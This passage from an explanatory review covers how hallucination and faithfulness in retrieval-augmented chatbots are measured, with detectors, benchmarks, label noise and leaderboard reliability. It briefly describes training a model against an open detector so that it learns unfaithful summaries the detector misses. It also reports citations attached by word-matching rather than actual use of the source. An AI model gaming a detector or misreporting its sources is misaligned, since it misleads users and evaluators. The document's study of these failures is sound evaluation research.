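Suppose the customer asked how long they had to return the headphones, how long the refund would take and whether they needed the box. The shop's reply answers only the first question correctly, so it scores 1/3. The rubric has no separate verdict for contradicting the source, so the wrong refund time would probably count as an added claim, although a contradiction is arguably more serious.

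Separate verdicts can show how errors change. Without instructions on how to use the source, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the source did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%. Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the source. For example, when the source said that many job sites prohibit bots, the model replied with an unqualified "No". Judges often miss such errors, and Mohammadi's results changed considerably with a different judge model.

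### Detectors that read internal states

The methods so far examine only the text of a reply. Other detectors use the internal vectors of the model that wrote it, as Sun and colleagues' ReDeEP does. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, take the vectors for the reply's eight most distinctive tokens, from a layer near the middle of the model, and average them into one vector v. A separate embedding model converts the source into another vector. A simple linear formula, fitted to 200 labelled examples, then gives that vector the same number of dimensions as v. Call the result d. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between them:

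D = √((v − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − d))

The matrix Σ records how much the differences between such vectors usually vary in each direction. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to a difference in a direction that normally varies little. The detector flags the reply if D is above a threshold chosen using the same 200 examples.

In one test, the detector flagged the reply "Yes, the therapy reduces mortality" if its distance from the source exceeded about 5.4. The distance was 3.2 when the source said that the therapy significantly reduced mortality, and 7.8 when it said that the therapy had no effect. When the source said only that researchers had evaluated the therapy in 100 patients, the distance was 5.9, so the detector flagged the reply. Yu, Xing and Han list this as a false alarm, but the flag seems right, since that source gives no result.

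The method is very fast:

| Detector | Correct ranking of a faithful and an unfaithful reply | Time per reply | Cost per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentAudit | 94.2% | 0.77 ms | $0.0006 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 94.8% | 5.3 s | $0.15 |
| Comparing ten sampled replies | 87.1% | 28.5 s | $0.45 |

These accuracy figures are for Llama 3 8B on medical questions. The $0.15 looks high compared with what Bal and Puhan paid, even allowing for their cheaper model, so the saving may be smaller than the table suggests. The test was fairly easy because Yu, Xing and Han created the unfaithful cases by replacing the source with one that contradicted the reply. On questions that required several facts, the detector ranked 82% to 86% of pairs correctly when the source was on topic but incomplete.

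A single distance can't show which claim is wrong. In the shop's reply, only the word "ten" contradicts the source, and the detector might not include it among the eight tokens. *TPA* (2025) describes a somewhat finer-grained detector that divides each token's probability among seven sources inside the model, then averages the shares separately for each part of speech. This found errors more reliably than averaging over all the words.

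Yu, Xing and Han tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Like ReDeEP, their detector doesn't work on most commercial models, although they suggest that a smaller open model could check the output instead.

### A near-perfect score with no source

Bal and Puhan compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions. They also ran GPT-4o mini on the same questions with no passages, and scored all the answers with DeepEval:

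| Passages supplied | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, by any of the five methods | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| None | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The answers with no source got the highest faithfulness score. Bal and Puhan call this a measurement artifact. DeepEval checks whether an answer contradicts its source, and these answers had no source to contradict. Under the RAGAS formula, the same answers should score about 0, because no source supports any of their claims. They would also be unfaithful under Dziri and colleagues' definition.

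Bal and Puhan prompted the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the documents didn't contain enough information. Some of the answers it gave without passages may have been this reply, which would help explain both the lack of contradictions and the low relevancy. They don't report how many were, though, and they describe the answers as generic statements about biomedicine.

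With its search turned off, the system gets its highest faithfulness score but its lowest average across all four measures, 0.316 compared with at least 0.772 for the other versions. A developer who compared only faithfulness scores would conclude that the system works best without search.

### Measures of relevance and completeness

Even with a good source, a model can raise its faithfulness score by writing less. If the shop's chatbot had replied only "Return postage is free", it would have scored 1 under both definitions. Faithfulness is a kind of precision because it measures how much of the reply is sound, not how much the reply leaves out.

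Completeness measures omissions. Suppose a full answer to the customer needs all four facts in the source. The original reply gives three of them correctly, for a completeness of 0.75, and the short reply gives one, for 0.25. Someone must first list the facts that a good answer needs. Es and colleagues designed RAGAS for developers who have no such list, so it measures relevance instead of completeness.

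For answer relevance, a language model reads only the reply and writes n questions that it could be answering. An embedding model then compares each of these, q_i, with the user's real question q:

AR = (1/n) Σ_i sim(q, q_i)

Here sim is cosine similarity. A vague or evasive reply tends to suggest different questions and gets a low score. The measure does not check whether a reply is true. "You have 30 days" and "You have 14 days" both suggest a question about the deadline, so they should score about the same.

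Es and colleagues also measure context relevance, the share of the source's sentences that help answer the question. If the customer asked only about the deadline, one of the four sentences would help, and the score would be 0.25. Bal and Puhan's other two measures also concern retrieval. They are contextual precision, which is the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant, and contextual recall, which measures whether those chunks contain everything the answer needs.

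Measuring retrieval separately is useful because a fall in faithfulness doesn't show which part of a system failed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that on 500 questions, RAGAS faithfulness fell by 19.3 points when the search was made worse and by 15.9 points when a weaker model wrote the answers. DeepEval, however, advises developers to treat a low score as a fault in the model that writes the answers.

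### Testing whether the model used the source

All the text-based scores compare a finished reply with the source text, so they can't show whether the model took its answer from that text. To find out, researchers change the source text and run the model again.

The leave-one-out method removes one passage at a time. As *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets it out, the effect of passage c_i on a reply Y to a question X is

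s_i = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without c_i, X)

where C is the full set of passages. If the model gives "14 days" a probability of 0.9 with the returns page and 0.3 without it, the effect is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability without the page is still 0.85, the effect is only about 0.06, which suggests that the model would have given that answer anyway.

The paper then converts the effects into shares of the total and credits any passage with at least an average share. This can be misleading. If the returns page has an effect of 0.06 and the other passages have none, its share is 100% and it gets all the credit, even though its effect was small.

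Repeated information causes another problem. If two pages both give the 14-day limit, removing either one may not change the answer, so each will appear unused. *CUE-R* (2026) found that removing two supporting passages together was far more harmful than removing either alone. Replacing passages was also consistently harmful, while duplicating one often left the answer unchanged.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well such removals identify where a claim came from. Across six models, leave-one-out had an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. Removing all the passages at once did somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751. A third method, which removed random combinations of passages 64 times per claim, scored 0.507 on the one model tested. According to the paper, this is because a passage can make a claim more probable without being its origin.

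### Correct citations that did not produce the answer

Wallat and colleagues added text to the source. They argue that if a citation reflects how the model reached its answer, adding an irrelevant document should not change the citation. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to cite documents.

The model first answered questions from five Wikipedia passages, with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited a document for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document, where it conveyed no fact. They ran the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase:

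| Document that received the phrase | Cited for it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Their headline figure of "up to 57%" is therefore the highest result from three conditions, not the share of all Command R+ citations that are unfaithful. The results suggest that the model often attaches citations by matching words. They are weaker evidence that the answers came from stored knowledge, because the model could have taken an answer from the right document and also cited the altered one. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the extra text does not change how the model reaches its answer.

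*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats the test on other models with an added control, and estimates that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they were built from, and one did slightly worse. This is unsurprising, because a model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether or not it used the document it cites.

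### The same question with and without the answer

PFaithBench, published by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, tests a model on each question twice, once with a source that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical source that lacks the key information. In the shop example, the second source would omit the sentence about five working days. A faithful model should answer "five working days" the first time and abstain the second.

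A judge model labels each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Three of the measures are:

- Over-answering = P(the model answers without the key information)
- Over-abstention = P(the model abstains with the key information)
- Strict accuracy = P(it answers correctly with the information and abstains without it)

Strict accuracy is calculated for each pair, so a model can't score well by always answering or always abstaining. Gemma 4 31B answered 76.5% of questions correctly when it had a sufficient source and abstained on 77.0% when it didn't, but it did both for only 57.6% of the pairs. That is close to the 59% we would expect if success on one version were unrelated to success on the other. The best of the 39 models, Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning turned on, reached 64.4%.

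For 35 of the models, over-answering was the more common error. Reasoning raised over-answering from 27.9% to 56.6% in Qwen3.6 27B but lowered it from 32.1% to 17.3% in Qwen3.5 9B.

The benchmark also tests whether a model's answer changes to match an altered source. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 791 questions with an original passage and with a version altered to contradict the facts. Gemma 4 31B gave the passage's answer 85.5% of the time with the original but 42.1% with the altered version. Some of its success with the original passages may therefore have come from stored knowledge.

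A training experiment shows why it matters to pair the same question with both a sufficient and an insufficient source. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that needed several facts, always with a sufficient source, and on simpler questions, always with an insufficient one. The model seems to have learned to recognize the type of question instead of checking the source. After this training, it answered 63.4% of the harder questions when the key information was missing, and abstained on 61.7% of the simpler ones when it was present. Training on matched pairs raised strict accuracy from 30.0% to 61.0% on the harder questions and from 39.5% to 75.3% on the simpler ones.

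Matched pairs take more work to prepare than a single source. For the simpler questions, a language model rewrote 1,000 passages to remove the answer, then two postgraduate students checked the results by hand and accepted 762.

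## How far the faithfulness scores can be trusted

Detectors miss some unfaithful answers and flag some faithful ones. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing a detector's results with human labels for the same answers.

### Checking a detector against people

The human labels contain errors too. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes training 18 annotators to compare each sentence of an answer with its source. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels per sentence. Some cases were close, such as an answer that names Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer when the article mentions only "Docter". The guidelines count that as unsupported, though many readers would probably accept it.

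Researchers often report agreement between annotators as kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of cases on which annotators agree, and P_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each label 10% of answers unfaithful. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Chen and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.46.

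Raw accuracy, the share of answers that a detector labels correctly, is misleading when few answers are unfaithful. On one set of questions, Chen and colleagues' judge model labeled 80.6% of answers correctly. Their other figures imply that about 18% of those answers were unfaithful. A detector that called every answer faithful would therefore have labeled about 82% correctly while finding none of the unfaithful ones.

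Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of sensitivity (the share of unfaithful answers that the detector flags) and specificity (the share of faithful answers that it passes). The judge had a sensitivity of 85.6% and a specificity of about 80%, so its balanced accuracy was about 83%. The detector that flags nothing would have a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

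### When few answers are unfaithful

Even a detector with high balanced accuracy can badly misstate how often a model makes errors. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful answers, and a chatbot is unfaithful in 2% of its answers. This is what happens with 1,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Faithful | 98 | 882 | 980 |
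| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The detector reports an error rate of 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate of 2%, and only 16% of its flags are right. Halving the true rate to 1% would lower the reported rate only to 10.8%.

A developer who knows the detector's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can correct for this. The share of answers flagged, f, depends on the true error rate r:

f = r · Se + (1 − r)(1 − Sp)

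Solving for r gives

r = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, r = (0.116 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.016/0.8 = 0.02, the true rate. Epidemiologists correct disease rates for imperfect tests in the same way.

The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. If the detector's specificity were 92%, it would flag 9.6% of the answers, and a developer who assumed 90% would calculate a negative error rate. Measuring a specificity of about 90% to within a percentage point takes roughly 3,500 labelled faithful answers. It may be easier to have people check all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest.

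### Collections of labelled answers

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2022) presents BEGIN, a collection of about 12,000 dialogue replies from models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. People labelled each reply as fully supported, not fully supported or generic. The researchers tested eight automatic measures and found that they relied on superficial cues. The measures could not reliably distinguish a faithful paraphrase from an unsupported reply, and they did worse when the source was longer. The models and measures are old now, but the later collections described here contain little or no conversation.

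In RAGTruth, six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, summarized articles, answered questions from retrieved passages and described businesses from structured data. Annotators marked the words that the source didn't support, but they seem to have missed a lot. Yu and colleagues, who built the claim checker RT4CHART, report that when a second team had two people independently recheck 408 of the responses, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled 2,675 responses themselves and found about 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as in the original labels. Stricter standards may explain part of both increases.

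Missing labels make detectors look less accurate than they are, because a correct flag on an unlabelled error counts as a false alarm. They may partly explain why only 48.2% of the RAGTruth answers that Chen and colleagues' judge flagged counted as unfaithful. The size of RT4CHART's lead over its best rival also depended on the labels. Its F1, which combines precision and recall as in Knowledge F1, was 0.776 against 0.424 on the 408 rechecked answers, and 0.845 against 0.724 on its own designers' labels.

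FaithBench concentrates on difficult cases. From the articles that the company Vectara uses to rank models, it takes 75 on which automatic detectors disagreed most. Ten models summarized each article, and people labelled the 750 summaries. They found "unwanted" hallucination in 396. Another 84 contained only "benign" additions, which are true but not in the article, and 67 were "questionable". The remaining 203 were consistent with their articles. Because the articles were chosen for their difficulty, these proportions don't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

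Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared detectors on several collections, leaving out the benign and questionable cases in FaithBench. These are some of the balanced accuracies when each detector read the whole summary at once:

| Detector | AggreFact (summaries by older models) | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
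| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6% | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high as judge | 82.1% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

The first two are small models trained to detect unsupported text. On FaithBench they did little better than chance, though the comparison is unfair to HHEM, Vectara's own detector. The articles were chosen based on disagreements among a group of detectors that included HHEM, so the collection contains many cases that HHEM got wrong.

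Splitting a summary into claims did not consistently help. It raised HHEM's score on FaithBench to 66.7%, but across four collections GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when checking claims and 76.6% when reading whole summaries with the prompt used in the table.

### Long sources and noisy labels

TRIVIA+ consists of the 3,224 answers that Chen and colleagues labelled. Its sources average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000, while the sources for RAGTruth's questions average 1,300. To find more errors, the researchers kept questions where a commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. People judged 35% of the collected answers unfaithful.

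Chen and colleagues tested several detectors, mostly built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The plain judge received one carefully written prompt, with no examples or training. These are the F1 scores:

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | TRIVIA+ | TRIVIA+, sources under 1,000 characters | TRIVIA+, sources over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.621 |
| Judge shown three examples | 0.628 | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.594 |
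| Comparison with three more sampled answers | 0.346 | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.508 |
| Mistral 7B trained on labelled answers | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.725 | 0.504 |

The plain judge had the highest score on TRIVIA+ and came fairly close to the trained detector on RAGTruth. Earlier work on RAGTruth had found that trained detectors beat judge models, and Chen and colleagues suggest that better language models and a better prompt explain the change. Their comparison may understate the judge's performance, because they set the thresholds of the trained detector and the sampling method, but not the judge, to maximize F1 on the test answers. The judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also dates from 2024, so current judges may well do better.

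All the detectors scored lower on long sources, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they degrade sharply. This conclusion is doubtful for the plain judge, because F1 tends to fall when fewer answers are unfaithful, and the share of unfaithful answers was 40.0% with short sources but 27.8% with long ones. If the judge had caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates for both, its F1 would still have fallen by about 0.09, the same as its actual drop. The trained detector's F1 fell by 0.22, so it did get worse. Its training had left out the longest 16% of the examples. ReDeEP, the detector that uses a model's internal activity, could not process 14% to 22% of the test answers because they needed more memory than the researchers' graphics card had.

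Chen and colleagues also tested the judge against labels produced by a language model. With three examples, the judge had an F1 of 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against the model's labels, even though only 74.9% of the model's labels were right. The judge and the labelling model made many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as a success. Label errors unrelated to the judge's own lowered its measured F1, which fell to 0.613 when the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random.

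Noisy labels did less harm in training, where they lowered the detector's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of noise.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara sells companies RAG systems, a hallucination detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations. Since 2023 it has published a widely used ranking of language models. Each model receives a set of articles and instructions to summarize each one using only the information in it. Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't affect a model's hallucination rate, so Vectara separately reports the share of articles each model summarized.

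HHEM is a small model trained for this task. The open version has 110 million parameters and was trained partly on RAGTruth's training examples, but Vectara keeps most details of the training confidential.

The original test for Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words. In an August 2025 copy of the leaderboard, the top models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.1%, and one of Vectara's own models had 0.9%. The difference between the highest and lowest of these rates is about five summaries, which could easily be chance and is much smaller than the detector's likely errors. Vectara gave this clustering at the top as a reason for replacing the test.

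Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, ranked the ten models in FaithBench by the number of summaries in which people had found hallucinations. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order.

Vectara's replacement test has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are difficult texts, such as a manual on how the pins of a processor determine its startup mode. When Vectara launched the test in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. These rates are much higher than the old ones, but Vectara had changed the articles, the instructions and the version of HHEM, so the increase doesn't show that models had become less faithful. Vectara's announcement includes no check of HHEM against human labels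 on the new articles. Vectara last updated the ranking in May 2026, according to *hallucination leaderboard*, a guide by the software vendor DEV.co.

### How FaithJudge uses human labels

Tamber and colleagues proposed a different detector, FaithJudge. Before assessing a summary, FaithJudge gives the judge model other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people marked in them and the relevant parts of the article. These examples show where models tend to go wrong on that article and how strict the annotators were.

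The researchers tested it on FaithBench by showing the judge nine labelled summaries of an article and asking about the tenth. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best detector that was shown no examples. The judge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. When it was shown more examples, it caught considerably more of the hallucinations but passed slightly fewer of the consistent summaries. Balanced accuracy fell to 77.6% when the researchers added the benign and questionable cases and counted them as hallucinations.

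FaithJudge also ranked the models more accurately, putting six of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 16 for the original leaderboard. It still tended to miss hallucinations, notably in summaries by the Command R, Mistral and Qwen models.

The researchers then used FaithJudge for a new leaderboard, which covers summaries of FaithBench articles and the three RAGTruth tasks. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5 72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.05%. These models are all at least a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

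These rates can't simply be corrected with the formula above, because a correction is valid only if the detector's error rates were measured on the same kind of answers as the score. FaithJudge flagged 27 of FaithBench's 203 consistent summaries, so at that rate a perfect model would have a hallucination rate of about 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the original paper was 7.63%, so the formula would give it a negative rate. FaithJudge must raise fewer false alarms on the RAGTruth tasks, where it flagged only one of Gemini's 139 answers to questions.

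FaithJudge also needs several human-labelled answers for every source. That is practical for a fixed test but not for a live chatbot, which may retrieve different passages for each question.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

A judge model might be lenient towards answers from its own family or in a style like its own. The designers of FACTS Grounding, another leaderboard, use judges from three companies for this reason. Tamber and colleagues looked for such a bias by having three models judge one another's answers. The table gives the number of answers flagged out of 511:

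| Author of the answers | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked its own answers first. Gemini ranked o3-mini-high ahead of itself by two answers, and Llama ranked itself last. There is weak evidence that Llama favoured its own answers, which made up 40% of those it flagged but 48% and 55% of those the other two judges flagged. However, Llama flagged more answers from every model, which would narrow the differences between models even without favouritism.

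The choice of judge changed the models' hallucination rates much more than their ranking. The same answers from o3-mini-high had a hallucination rate of 6% with Gemini as the judge and 18% with Llama, so rates from leaderboards with different judges are not comparable. The experiment covered only three models, and all three judges had human-labelled examples in their prompts. A judge without examples might be more biased.

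Compared with using o3-mini-high alone, combining the judges by majority vote raised balanced accuracy on RAGTruth's summaries from 84.9% to 88.0% but lowered it on the questions from 85.4% to 83.8%. Tamber and colleagues kept a single judge to reduce computing costs.

The evidence about style is stronger for trained detectors. Chen and colleagues' trained detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a collection for which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request, but below 0.7 on natural errors. It had probably learned the style of deliberately wrong answers, much as the FaithDial classifier may have learned the style of the rewritten replies. The plain judge also did better on HaluEval, with an F1 of 0.825, but half of the answers there are wrong, which by itself raises F1.

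### Whether summaries can stand in for dialogue

Summarizing is a convenient test because the source is always present and the model has to use it. In a conversation, the user may ask about something the source doesn't cover, refer to an earlier turn or make a remark that calls for a friendly reply. Vectara's test includes none of this, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRIVIA+ has no multi-turn conversations either.

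FaithJudge's results by task allow a partial check, since answering a single question is closer to dialogue than summarizing is:

| Model | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth questions | Descriptions from structured data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.9% | 9.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Phi-4 | 44.4% | 4.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 12.2% | 51.3% |

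A model's rate of unfaithful answers on one task is a poor guide to its rate on another. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B did equally badly on the summaries, but Llama's rate was nearly three times as high as Phi-4's on questions and twice as high on structured data. The models' ranking is more stable. Across all 12 models in the paper, the rank correlation between FaithBench summaries and questions is about 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few models and so few errors on the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on both tasks. A developer can probably use a summary test to help rule out a weak model, but not to predict how often a chatbot will be unfaithful.

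### Whether models train for the test

A public test can lose its value if developers train their models on it or choose the model versions that score best on it. Vectara replaced its articles with a new set that it does not publish. It says the new set is meant to prevent "overfitting" to one style of evaluation.

The new articles are longer and harder, which would have raised the rates anyway, so the rise after the change does not prove that models had learned the old test. The poor results of the leading reasoning models suggest that their developers were not optimizing for this kind of summary, though that is weak evidence about the old test. Training on a collection does not guarantee a high score on it. HHEM-2.1-Open was trained on RAGTruth's training examples, but its balanced accuracy on RAGTruth's summaries was only 64.4%.

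Even if the articles are hidden, a developer could still train for the test by downloading the open version of HHEM and rewarding a model for summaries that HHEM scores highly. The model might become more faithful, or it might learn to write unfaithful summaries that HHEM doesn't flag. Copying sentences from the article would also raise the score, as Tamber and colleagues note, though Vectara limits summaries to 20% of the article's length, so a model couldn't copy all of it.

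Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. Outsiders can't relabel the summaries, as Yu and colleagues did for RAGTruth, and DEV.co warns that the open detector may behave differently from the commercial one. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Vectara, which chooses the articles and also runs and sells the detector.

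## Errors that carry over from one turn to the next

Most of the tests so far score one answer to one question. In a conversation, the prompt also contains what the user and the model have already written, so a mistake in an early reply can affect later ones.

Suppose the customer with the sale headphones asks the shop's chatbot four questions. The first is how long they have to return the headphones. The search finds only the general rule, so the chatbot answers 30 days instead of 14. The second is "Do they need their box?", which is useless as a search query until something replaces "they" with "the headphones". The third is about returning a gift card. The page on returning goods is still in the prompt, and the chatbot could easily quote it even though it doesn't apply to gift cards. The last question is, "Since I have 30 days for the headphones, can I send them back on day 25?" The false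 premise came from the chatbot, and the prompt now contains it twice. If the chatbot replies "Yes, that's fine", it accepts the customer's premise by treating its own earlier error as evidence.

### Searching in the middle of a conversation

Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) built the *MTRAG* benchmark from 110 conversations averaging 7.7 turns. Annotators questioned a live RAG system about Wikipedia articles, financial advice, government websites or cloud software. After each question, they corrected the system's choice of passages and its reply before going on, editing 92% of the replies. Each turn became one of 842 test items, which consist of the corrected conversation so far and the next question.

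Systems usually handle words like "they" with query rewriting, as the course tutor at Deakin University does. In one example from MTRAG, a language model rewrites "its address?", which follows a question about Apple, as "What is the address of Apple Inc?" Sending the whole conversation to the search engine worked worse than sending the last message alone. The retriever often returned the same passages again, which doesn't help when the topic has changed, for example from headphones to gift cards.

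A follow-up benchmark from Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), in *MTRAG-UN*, has 666 test items and more of the difficult kinds of question. This table gives the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five results, using the best retriever in both studies:

| Questions | Last message only | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| MTRAG, all | 49% | 52% |
| MTRAG-UN, all | 40% | 49% |
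| MTRAG-UN, clear on their own | 40% | 46% |
| MTRAG-UN, dependent on earlier turns | 39% | 52% |

Rewriting helped most with questions that depend on earlier turns. These made up 46% of the questions in MTRAG-UN but only 18% in MTRAG.

Even with rewriting, the search found 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions in MTRAG and 47% for later ones. Unclear references explain little of this gap, because the search still found only 48% for later questions that made sense on their own. The gap may partly come from how Katsis and colleagues made the conversations. The opening questions came from existing question sets, or annotators wrote them from a chosen document, so a matching passage was probably easy to find. The annotators then had to vary their later questions to require new passages.

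In 2026, MTRAG became the basis of a competition at SemEval, a workshop where teams test their systems on the same data. Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the questions and came second of 38 teams in retrieval. Their retrieval showed no clear decline as conversations got longer, which suggests that length alone need not harm a search. But they came 20th of 29 at answering from the passages they had retrieved, which they attribute mainly to having no special handling for unanswerable questions.

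### Questions the documents don't answer

MTRAG first uses a judge model to classify whether a reply amounts to "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, such a reply scores 1 and any other scores 0. On an answerable question, "I don't know" scores 0, and other replies get separate marks for faithfulness, measured by RAGAS, and for how well they match a human-written answer.

Katsis and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The models' scores dropped sharply on unanswerable questions. Nearly all of them also did worse on later turns than on the first, even when given the right passages, so poor retrieval isn't the only cause. A year later, Rosenthal and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models often abstained when they should have, though most of the other models still did worse on unanswerable questions.

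The competition's even better results are partly misleading. According to IBM's *MTRAGEval*, the organisers' page for the competition, GPT-4o scored 0.60 overall on the original benchmark when given the right passages, compared with 0.89 for the human-written answers. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won that part of the competition with 0.78 on new questions. The system collected replies from seven models and had GPT-4o mini pick the most faithful one. The team noticed that all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, so they added a rule that output "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing. The rule got full marks on more than a fifth of the questions that counted towards the score. A real search nearly always returns something, so the rule would rarely help a live chatbot.

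Some models answered even when the source was empty. Without the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 79.4% of these questions and Qwen2.5 32B on only 23.7%. When the team revised a prompt to encourage "the most helpful answer possible", the score in a trial run fell from 0.757 to 0.648, mostly because the model abstained less.

The labels may also be wrong. In MTRAG-UN, annotators marked a question as unanswerable if they could find no relevant passage, but a better search might find one. A system that answered such a question correctly would lose marks. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) is about this kind of distortion.

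If a user asks about "the fast food chain" and the documents cover several, the model should ask which one. Rosenthal and colleagues found that models usually picked a plausible interpretation and answered. Such an answer can be fully supported by a retrieved passage and still be about the wrong chain. In the competition data, five of the six models that Bondarenko and colleagues compared scored between 0.32 and 0.37 on questions that needed clarification, and Qwen3 235B scored 0.57. Having the judge choose the most faithful of several replies worked slightly better than choosing one at random (0.37 against 0.35), but worse than the best single model. Bondarenko and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the judge sometimes choosing a confident answer over a request for clarification.

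None of these results shows whether models repeat their own errors, because people had corrected the earlier replies. MTRAG counts an answer as faithful if it rests on an earlier turn, which is reasonable when people have corrected that turn but risky in live conversations, where they haven't. Lupart and colleagues found that answer quality declined in longer conversations, but they left faithfulness out of that analysis because they assumed it did not depend on length.

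### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues in effect tested that assumption by having each model continue from its own uncorrected replies. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier audit of commercial legal research tools. Half of the research questions are about papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

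After each of the first two replies, another language model writes a natural follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns. Except in programming, every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. The model answering the questions chooses the sources, either from memory or by searching the web.

A judge system then checks the citations. It extracts cited claims, and Fan and colleagues sample five per reply. For each claim, the system runs up to five rounds of web searches and opens the most promising pages and PDFs. It selects the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words, and GPT-5 mini decides whether the cited work exists and whether it fully supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of factual questions,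 but described the set as including "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

Opening the full text is the main improvement over SAFE, an earlier automatic checker. SAFE reads only the excerpts in search results, so it can reject a true claim when the supporting sentence is deep in a paper.

For programming, the judge instead examines the whole reply and marks it as hallucinated if it contains any invented package, import or function, or a made-up option for a real function.

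### How far to trust the judge

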